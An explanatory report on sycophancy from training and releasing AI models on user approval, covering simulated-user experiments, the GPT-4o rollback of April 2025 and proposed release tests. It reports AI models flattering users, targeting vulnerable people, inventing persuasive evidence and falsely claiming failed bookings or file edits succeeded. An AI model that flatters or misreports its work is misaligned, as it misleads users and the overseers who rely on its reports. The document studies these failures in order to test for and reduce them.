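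Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The researchers used two sycophancy tests that Anthropic published in 2023. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it. Scores often differed little from the original model's even when every user in training was gameable, and they didn't differ when only 2% were.

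The harmful behaviour spread beyond the training conversations. The model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings, a setting it hadn't trained on. The sycophancy tests missed this behaviour because they contained no failed tools and no profiles of people who trusted the chatbot too much. Adding safety data improved some models' scores on these tests without making them much safer in the therapy-like setting, so a developer relying on the scores might have released a harmful model with more confidence.

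### The problem with simulated users

The main objection to this work is that the researchers built users who rewarded harm and then found that training produced harmful behavior. In the overspending conversations, they told the rating model that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the advice setting, they made harmful actions lead to good experiences, which raised later ratings. The booking tool always failed, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking afterwards. This instruction probably ruled out some honest replies that users would have liked, such as an offer to book elsewhere.

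Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup were unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. Given the targeting result, their argument requires only a small minority of people to behave like their gameable users.

That is a good answer to the claim that real users are too sensible for this to matter, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real product. Approval supplied nearly all the reward in these experiments, whereas hearts were only one of Meta's three rewards. The researchers also trained only on the highest and lowest sixteenths of ratings. If they selected these from all users' ratings combined, a 2% minority that gave the highest ratings could have supplied up to 32% of the positive examples. Real feedback might have a similar bias, since people with strong feelings may be the most likely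 to leave a rating, but nobody has shown that gameable users rate more often.

Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including the companion app Chai. This suggests a link, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people, regardless of what their developers optimise for. Anthropic's study of thumbs-up ratings in real conversations found users approving of risky replies, but it did not test whether training on that approval led Claude to target anyone.

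### Approval from people who cannot check the answer

Williams and colleagues had no real users, so they pointed to an experiment in which people had judged models' outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the outputs were correct. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the programmers had ten minutes per program.

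Training raised the share of outputs that people accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but barely improved correctness. With a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. People didn't seem to be making less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

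On the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own simple tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that in about 86% to 88% of cases, the code had cut the passage too short for the model to work out the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check whether it was true.

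Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). When they kept the newer setup but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result was therefore fragile, even apart from the missing text. They reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had similar but milder problems, and roughly a third of its prompts were cut off.

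According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This defence is more convincing for end users than for annotators. A company can give annotators the source text and more time, but people often ask an assistant about a document because they don't want to read it. Hiding most of the document from the assistant too is harder to justify, since it makes an honest, correct answer nearly impossible.

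Carroll also co-led the 2024 targeting study, so he has now weakened some of the evidence that his own study cited. But he and his co-authors limit their doubts to ordinary training on annotators' ratings. They say that training on user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

### Evidence from later assistants and agents

*RLHS* (2025) similarly found that as researchers trained a model on immediate satisfaction in a shopping task, its ratings rose steadily while its true usefulness to customers fell sharply. The model learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't meet, such as 8K resolution. When the ratings accounted for simulated later consequences, the model became more truthful.

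Real users of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, now often report failures like the booking one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of agents going wrong, and in 679 of them (10.3%) the agent had misrepresented what it did. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. Because these accounts are complaints, they don't show how often agents make false reports, and they include only the cases that users discovered.

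Many of these agents may not have recognised that anything had failed. In 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error, but 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value that looked normal. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents made up a value or a reason for not giving one in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Almost all the variation depended on whether the tool's response made the failure clear. Agents told that a tool had failed reported it honestly, and adding one sentence to the prompt about how to report failures reduced dishonest replies by about 90%.

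These findings make approval a less likely explanation for many false reports, because a model trained to hide bad news should also hide errors that appear plainly in a tool's output. In the 2024 booking experiment, the model did hide such an error. A developer worried about approval should therefore mainly check whether the model hides more of these errors as training goes on. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable kind of test, which fixes the tool's failure in advance and varies the pressure from the user, so any false claim of success is easy to identify.

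Targeting can have causes other than training on approval. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies companies that give a customer-service assistant a hidden sales goal. It compares replies to customers who disclose a vulnerability with replies to otherwise similar customers who state the opposite, and checks whether the assistant uses the disclosure to push a choice it wouldn't otherwise recommend. An assistant that does so may only be following the company's instructions. A developer could test whether training on approval was responsible by running the same comparison on the model before and after that training, with the same instructions each time.

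## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and a live test suggested that users liked the result. Within days, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people. Training the model on user approval probably contributed to the flattery. Approval also clearly failed as a release test, because OpenAI relied on users' favourable reactions when it decided to release the update.

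OpenAI rolled out the update between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) describes how users were complaining about excessive praise by the weekend. Altman conceded that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

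### Replies that users objected to

Some of the best-known replies were answers to jokes. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that the user "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in February 2026.

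Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a third, more alarming reply. A user said they were off their medication and were picking up radio signals from inside the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". The reply praised the user for describing symptoms that may need urgent medical care.

These examples come from users who chose what to post, and some were trying to provoke a ridiculous answer. They show how far the model would go, but not how often. OpenAI's description is better evidence that the problem was general. The company wrote that the update was noticeably more sycophantic, and that besides flattering users it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

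The behaviour also broke OpenAI's written rules. Under the Model Spec, the assistant was already supposed to avoid sycophancy and respond to users' ideas like "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. The update was therefore a failure by OpenAI's existing definition of good behaviour. OpenAI needed to train the model to follow that definition, and to test whether it did before release.

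### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a more detailed post on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what that primary reward measured.

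An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the café owner asks about her plan, and the developer scores two possible answers with a primary reward and an approval reward:

| Answer | Primary reward | Approval reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: she loses 30 cents on every cup | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattery: the plan is bold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval has a share w of the total weight, and the primary reward has the rest, the combined scores are

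correction: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattery: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once 0.7w is more than 0.2, which happens when w is above 2/7, or about 29%.

A developer can cross this line without changing the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward keeps a weight of 1 and the developer adds approval with a weight of 0.5, making approval a third of the total weight. Flattery then scores 1.05 and the correction scores 1.00. The primary reward still scores the correction higher by the same margin as before, but the weighted approval reward favors flattery by a larger one.

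The example also shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. If approval starts with 20% of the weight, raising its share to 27% still leaves the correction with the higher score, 0.692 to 0.681. If approval stays at 20% but a memory feature lets the assistant tailor its praise to the café owner, the flattering answer's approval score might rise from 0.9 to 1.0. The correction would still score higher, 0.72 to 0.68. But if the developer makes both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.708 to 0.692. A team that tested each change alone and looked only at which answer came first would find nothing wrong.

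The 29% line isn't a safe limit, though, because extra weight on approval narrows the correction's lead and so produces more flattery even while the correction remains ahead. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty for drifting from it is β = 0.05, the formula for the best solution to the training objective gives these results:

| Weight on approval | Correction's score | Flattery's score | Flattering answers after training |
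|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 7% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 23% |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 55% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 83% |

Raising the weight from 10% to 20% more than triples the rate of flattery, although the correction wins at both weights. Raising it from 20% to 30% more than doubles the rate.

OpenAI has published neither its weights nor its scores, so outsiders cannot tell where on such a scale the April update fell. The example shows only that the company's explanation is coherent, in that a modest new reward could have had a large effect, particularly in conversations where the primary reward scored the franker answer only slightly higher.

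### The decision to release the update

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reported about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Spot checks by experts | How the model felt in use to staff who know the Model Spec well | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |
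| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No specific results |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of the release process. Even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the update, because OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

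OpenAI says it finally had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and A/B results. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. A feeling that a model is slightly off is weak evidence, and some of the testers were more concerned about its tone and style than about anything they called sycophancy. A company that let a few employees veto whatever they disliked could replace its users' tastes with its staff's. But OpenAI could also have postponed the release while someone wrote a test for what bothered the testers. A few dozen questions about bad business plans might have been enough. If the delay had turned out to be unnecessary, users would have waited a little longer for an update that OpenAI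 expected to be fairly subtle.

The A/B result was also less independent of training than it looked, because OpenAI had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up and the test counted thumbs-up. Either greater usefulness or better flattery should raise a model's score on such a test. The side-by-side choices and usage patterns were different measurements, but they also recorded what users liked. Only the expert testers had the job of comparing the model's manner with a written standard.

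Two things might explain why users in the test liked a model that so many users complained about days later. The complaints may have come from an unrepresentative minority, since people who post screenshots on X aren't a random sample. People's opinions of praise can also change as they get more of it. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her instincts. She says this felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. If she had rated the first of those answers, she might well have given it a thumbs-up. But a rating of one answer can't record her doubt, which was about how ChatGPT would have answered if her ideas had been worse.

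OpenAI has not said whether thumbs ratings fell after the full release. It says only that it spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that by Sunday the model's behaviour clearly wasn't meeting its expectations. The average rating could have stayed high even as the company decided to withdraw the model.

### The version called HH

In November 2025, the New York Times published a more detailed account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The article reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, which OpenAI then tested on some of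 its users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". An unnamed member of the team said it found that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three unnamed employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

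This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's post of 2 May, in which the company said that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests, and OpenAI does acknowledge that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But OpenAI describes discounting a vague impression, whereas the Times reports that the responsible team had identified the fault users would complain about and the company released the model anyway. The Times's account is more damaging, and it depends on people whose positions and motives readers can't assess.

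In the Times's account, OpenAI's interest in return visits is on the record. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the product, and that this was controversial at the time. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company also looks at how many people return, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". The Times names no source for its report that HH succeeded in bringing users back.

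OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, and one of its proposed remedies was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy looks weaker if HH did bring users back more often. Return visits are a common way to measure satisfaction over a longer period than a click, and they would have pointed to the same flattering model that users preferred immediately. An A/B test lasting months might have given a different result, because people could have tired of the praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say how long the test ran.

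Engineers at OpenAI had reasons to trust users' choices. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes how the company trained GPT-4o before the April update. ChatGPT was showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which one they preferred. Staff called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). One person who worked on the model described the effect on ChatGPT's daily use as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Apart from GPT-4o's position on the public leaderboard, all of this comes from unnamed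 people.

The reported gap between the science tests and LM Arena could have been a sign of trouble or of success. Most people don't use ChatGPT to solve research problems, so a model can become more useful to them without getting better at science. Its answers can also become easier to read, which voters would be right to reward. But when approval rises and measured ability doesn't, a developer needs to find out what people are approving of before training more heavily on their choices.

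### What OpenAI has not shown

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The company published no experiment that isolated the effect of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Such an experiment would be simple to design but expensive to run. OpenAI could retrain the April model without the thumbs reward, keeping everything else the same, then give both versions the same sycophancy test. Training eight versions, one for each combination of the three changes, would also show whether the changes were worse together than separately. OpenAI did test its changes individually before combining them, but it had no release test for sycophancy at the time, so those tests can't replace this experiment.

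The Times is more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that "the culprit" was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The article doesn't say who told the reporters this or how the teams established it. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, gave a milder explanation in public, writing in a Reddit discussion that Georgetown Law cites that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback.

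OpenAI's two posts also leave it unclear how new the thumbs reward was. The second says that the April update "introduced" it, but the first describes thumbs ratings as an established part of how the company trains its models to apply the Model Spec. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the April update seemed to be the first to use the ratings this way, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps the company had previously used them to select training examples and only began using them as a direct reward in April, or it might already have had a similar reward and added another. OpenAI hasn't explained the discrepancy. If thumbs ratings were already part of the reward, the April problem could have come from how much weight they got rather than from using them at all.

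OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the "sycophant-y" versions that Altman had complained about, and report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Mint also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. This further complicates the explanation, because a reward that OpenAI first added in April can't have caused flattery in a model from March. Training on side-by-side choices might have, in which case user approval would still be responsible, but not through the April reward.

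The system prompt may have contributed too. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the change. According to Goldman, the earlier prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the later one instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI has not confirmed this wording in its posts, but Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI says that changing the prompt on Sunday night mitigated much of the harm, so the behaviour depended at least partly on instructions. The company still replaced the whole model a day later, which suggests that better instructions weren't enough.

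The Georgetown Law brief goes further than this evidence allows. It describes the update as reward hacking, in which the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. This is plausible, but it assumes that the thumbs reward was the main cause. The brief also lists departures from OpenAI's safety teams and cuts to safety testing time, but does not show that either affected the decision to release this update.

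The update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for all the harm people have since linked to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and describe conversations that lasted weeks or months. Whether the chatbot caused such crises is disputed, but if it did, versions that OpenAI kept in service must have contributed.

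The evidence is therefore stronger that user approval failed as a basis for releasing the model than that it failed as a training reward. OpenAI has said that it released the model because of positive signals from users, and that this was a mistake. It has said only that the reward based on thumbs ratings probably helped make the model sycophantic. The studies of human choices and the experiments with simulated users make this likely, but they can't show how much of the flattery came from thumbs ratings and how much from side-by-side choices, memory, fresher data or the system prompt.

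### What OpenAI promised to change

In the first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, and to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities, and said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. The second post concentrated on how the company approves a release. OpenAI said it would:

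- treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process;
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch;
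- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The first promise would have made the most difference in April, because it allows the company to stop a release based on a tester's judgment. OpenAI still decides how serious an objection must be. If testers said only that the model felt slightly off, a manager could follow the new rule and release the model anyway. A sycophancy evaluation makes that harder because it puts a number on the objection, which someone then has to explain.

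Volunteer testing could help or make things worse, depending on what OpenAI asks the volunteers to do. If they only give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the company will get more of the data that misled it in April. Volunteers who use a model for a week and then write about it might notice the constant praise, as Goldman did.

Training a model directly against sycophancy is also risky. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". The April update was easy to catch because its flattery was crude. An assistant that praised the café owner's plan in measured language, with a minor caveat about parking, would have drawn fewer complaints and could have cost her just as much money.

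Outsiders have had little opportunity to check whether OpenAI kept its promises. By the end of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI later said that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and it has since reported much lower rates of sycophancy in newer models, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from users who loved it.

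OpenAI continued to rely on user approval. In December 2025, with Google gaining on ChatGPT, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo to staff and said OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues report that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman told them that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The company had already used expert review and extensive testing in April, so its promise to let them overrule users matters more than having them in place.

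## Testing for sycophancy and correcting the signal

OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked good, but the company released the update without testing how often the model flattered people. A similar release needs several such tests, because a model can pass any one of them and still flatter. Tests on stored prompts are inexpensive and put no users at risk, so they should come before conversations with experts and a live A/B test.

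### Matched prompts

The quickest test gives a model the same text twice and changes only who holds the opinion. In one prompt, the café owner sets out her costs and says she plans to sell coffee at $1 a cup. In the other, she gives the same figures but says the plan is a stranger's. The model should reach the same verdict both times because the figures are the same. If it endorses 35% of plans when they are the user's and 20% of the same plans when they are a stranger's, the 15-point gap measures how far it defers to the user, without anyone having to decide which plans are good.

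In a stricter version of the test, testers present each dispute twice, changing only which party is the user. Suppose that over 100 disputes, the model sides with the user 75 times when the user is the first party and 65 times when the user is the second. In at least 40 disputes (75 + 65 − 100), it must have sided with whichever party was the user.

Matched prompts can't detect a model that praises everyone, because it praises a stranger's plan as much as the user's and so shows no gap. Some gaps are also legitimate. A pharmacist's opinion about a dose is evidence about the dose, so prompts that change who holds an opinion should keep that person's expertise the same. A small gap also doesn't rule out other ways of winning approval. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to game simulated users often scored about the same as the original model on a test of this kind.

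### Claims of known validity

To catch a model that praises everyone, testers need claims they already know to be true or false. They have a user assert something false and count how often the model corrects it. They should first ask the model about each claim neutrally and drop any it gets wrong, so that a failure to correct the user reflects deference rather than ignorance.

The test set also needs true claims, because a model that objected to everything would correct every false one. The correction rate means little without the rate at which the model challenges users who are right. A grader that judges the user's claim before the model's answer, like the one Meta's researchers built, can extend the test from simple facts to open-ended advice.

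This test is weakest when people don't state a claim. The café owner might ask for a launch announcement and mention her price and costs in passing, without ever saying that volume will make up the difference. A model that reliably corrects "the capital of Australia is Sydney" could still write the announcement without pointing out her mistake, so some test items should hide the mistake inside a request for something else. Many of the questions on which people most want reassurance, such as whether to leave a partner, also have no answer key.

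### Pressure over several turns

A model that corrects a user once may give way when the user objects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. The pushback may not account for the whole difference, since people may object most in conversations where it is already hardest for the model to stay neutral. A release test can measure the effect of an objection by running the same conversation with and without it.

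A test should also repeat the objection, because a fault that looks minor in a single exchange can add up over a long argument. If a model holds its position 95% of the time at each objection, it holds it through five in a row only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Anthropic found that users applied pressure in different ways, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and a test should include several of them. Some objections should contain real new evidence, because a model that never changed its mind would otherwise get a perfect score.

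Anthropic also uses a harder version called prefilling, which gives the new model a real conversation that an older model handled badly, as if the earlier replies were its own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so changing course is difficult. Anthropic reported that in an earlier test of this kind, on a problem other than sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Because the test supplies the bad replies, it measures whether a model can recover from them but not how often the model would write such replies itself.

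### Conversations with experts

Experts are most useful for finding faults that have no test yet. An accountant who talks to the model about a café might notice that its answer got the thirty cents right but left out rent. A stored prompt would reveal that omission only if somebody had already thought to check for it. OpenAI faced a fault it had no test for in April 2025, when some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off.

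A feeling like that is easy to overrule, so the release process should make it harder to ignore. The testers can compare the old and new models without knowing which is which, write down their objections before they see the A/B result, and agree in advance on what kind of objection will delay the release. Experts can also help write the standard for judging responses. In October 2025, OpenAI said that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that responses falling short of its standard had dropped by 65% to 80%.

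Experts can't hold enough conversations to find rare failures. If they hold 60 and see no flattery, the true rate of flattery could still be as high as about 5%. They also know they are testing the model, and few of them will sound like someone who has already told their family about the café.

### A/B tests by topic and user group

Only a live test shows how people react to a model in their own conversations, but the overall approval rate may not show where a change came from. Sorting the prompts by topic, as Han and colleagues did with a classifier, shows whether approval has risen mainly in emotional conversations. If it has, a release manager should have someone read the answers in those conversations. If approval rises just as much for translation and debugging, better answers are a more likely explanation.

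Breaking the results down by type of user can show whether a gain comes from new users, heavy users or people who often ask for reassurance. But it can't reveal harm that users approve of, so the developer has to grade the answers as well as count the reactions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes how the company took a random sample of responses from early A/B tests and estimated how often they were sycophantic.

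Breaking results down by group also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will show a significant difference when none exists. The developer should name the groups that matter before the test starts and check any unexpected difference in other groups on fresh data.

### When users like a model that corrects them less

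Suppose a new model raises the share of positive ratings from 60% to 63%, but corrects only 65% of 400 false claims, where the old model corrected 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in corrections is about 9 to 21 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 40 claims, the interval would have run from a 34-point fall to a 4-point rise, which includes no change. A test with a few dozen claims might be enough to detect sycophancy as blatant as the April update's, but not a subtler case.

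As the correction rate falls, the share of false claims that go uncorrected rises from 20% to 35%, an increase of three-quarters. If users state a false belief they are about to act on in 2% of conversations, then out of every 100,000 conversations, the old model leaves 400 such beliefs uncorrected and the new one leaves 700. If the people who leave ratings are typical, the new model also produces 3,000 more conversations that users like.

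If a manager weighed these against each other, the new model would come out ahead unless an uncorrected belief were at least ten times as bad as a liked conversation is good. But some of the 3,000 liked conversations may be ones in which the model failed to correct someone. The café owner's conversation would count as both a harm and a benefit, and it would count as a benefit only because the model failed to correct the owner.

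Correction should therefore be a condition for release, which extra approval can't buy back. A workable rule has four parts:

1. The new model corrects false claims about as often as a fixed reference model, with a margin of, say, three points.
2. It wrongly challenges true claims no more often than the reference model, with the same margin.
3. Someone has answered every serious objection from the expert testers in writing.
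4. Among the versions that meet these conditions, the developer releases the one that users prefer.

Under this rule, the model in the example is not released, because even the most favourable end of the interval, a 9-point fall, is outside the margin.

If the rule rejected a model only for a statistically significant fall, almost any model would pass a test too small to detect one. The rule should instead put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie within the margin. If the true correction rate is 80% for both models, the developer needs about 2,800 claims to have an 80% chance of passing the new one. Giving both models the same claims and comparing their answers in pairs usually reduces that number.

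The reference model has to stay fixed as well. If each release only had to come within three points of the previous one, five releases could lower the correction rate from 80% to 65% without breaking the rule.

A rule like this will sometimes delay a good model. If most of the lost corrections concern trivia, such as a film's release year that a user got wrong in passing, the reviewers may reasonably make an exception, but they should base it on reading those answers, not on a good A/B result.

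### Reducing the weight on approval

When a release is blocked, the simplest way to fix the model is to retrain it with a lower weight on approval, so that the other rewards determine the outcome in more of the close cases. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was effective at limiting over-optimisation. The lower of their two weights on hearts prevented the repeated goodbyes but also reduced the increase in hearts by about two-thirds.

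Giving thumbs ratings less weight in training reduces the pressure towards everything users like, both good and bad. A developer who lowers the weight enough to stop the flattery may also lose useful feedback on unclear or tedious answers.

Han and colleagues suggest a more selective approach, which is to count approval only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score. With a threshold τ, the reward becomes

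reward = H, if H is below τ

reward = H + w × A, if H is at least τ

where H is the helpfulness score, A the approval score and w the weight on approval. Take the scores from the earlier café example, with helpfulness as the primary reward: 0.8 and 0.4 for the correction, 0.6 and 0.9 for flattery. At w = 0.5, flattery won by 1.05 to 1.00. With a threshold of 0.7, the flattering answer gets no credit for approval, and the correction wins by 1.00 to 0.60.

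The researchers proposed this as a way to stop unnecessary goodbyes but left testing it for future work. An obvious weakness is that it gives the assistant a strong incentive to write flattery that is just good enough to qualify. If the flattering answer adds a sensible paragraph about parking and its helpfulness score rises to 0.72, it clears the threshold and scores 1.17.

The threshold's reliability also depends on the model that applies it. Annotators often prefer agreement too, so a helpfulness model trained on their choices may give flattery a passing score. At Meta, the helpfulness model would also have to score the prompts the company had reserved for the heart model.

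### Adding cases that call for correction

Most users are right about most things, so a random sample of their choices contains few examples from which a model could learn to disagree. Suppose users are right in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and people choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong. A reward model whose only input is whether an answer agrees with the user will learn that agreement wins 67% of the time. If the developer gives the 100 comparisons where the user is wrong half the total weight, that figure falls to 55%.

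Rebalancing helps because such a model can now predict people's choices much better by learning to tell the two kinds of case apart than by always favouring agreement. But rebalancing alone doesn't make it prefer correction; people must also have chosen the correction reasonably often. If the café owner and everyone like her prefer flattery, extra copies of their choices make the problem worse, and the developer needs labels from another source.

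Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the patterns of pushback that had preceded sycophantic replies. Claude produced two responses to each, and a separate instance of Claude supplied the labels by grading how well the responses followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic reports that in a test prefilled with real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and that sycophancy also fell in other kinds of guidance.

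In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Drawing on what the user had said earlier, instead of simply contradicting them, is closer to what a good adviser would do, and a higher correction rate alone wouldn't show this difference.

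Anthropic changed many things between the two models, and it says it can't attribute the improvement to the new data. A clean test would be to train the same model with and without the artificial conversations. Using Claude as the grader also risks passing on its blind spots, and a rubric that rewards harmony can teach a model to agree.

OpenAI used a similar approach for false reports. It gave a version of GPT-5 tasks that the model couldn't complete, some of them with disabled tools, and rewarded the model for admitting this. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, hiding a failed booking earned a better rating. On a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI measured deception in 11% of cases for the GPT-5 version, against 61% for the earlier o3. The main risk of such training is overcorrection, so a developer should repeat the test afterwards with true claims and working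 tools.

### Using thumbs-down to find faults

A developer can also stop rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings and use thumbs-down ratings to choose which conversations to investigate. A reviewer checks what went wrong, and only confirmed faults become training examples or test cases.

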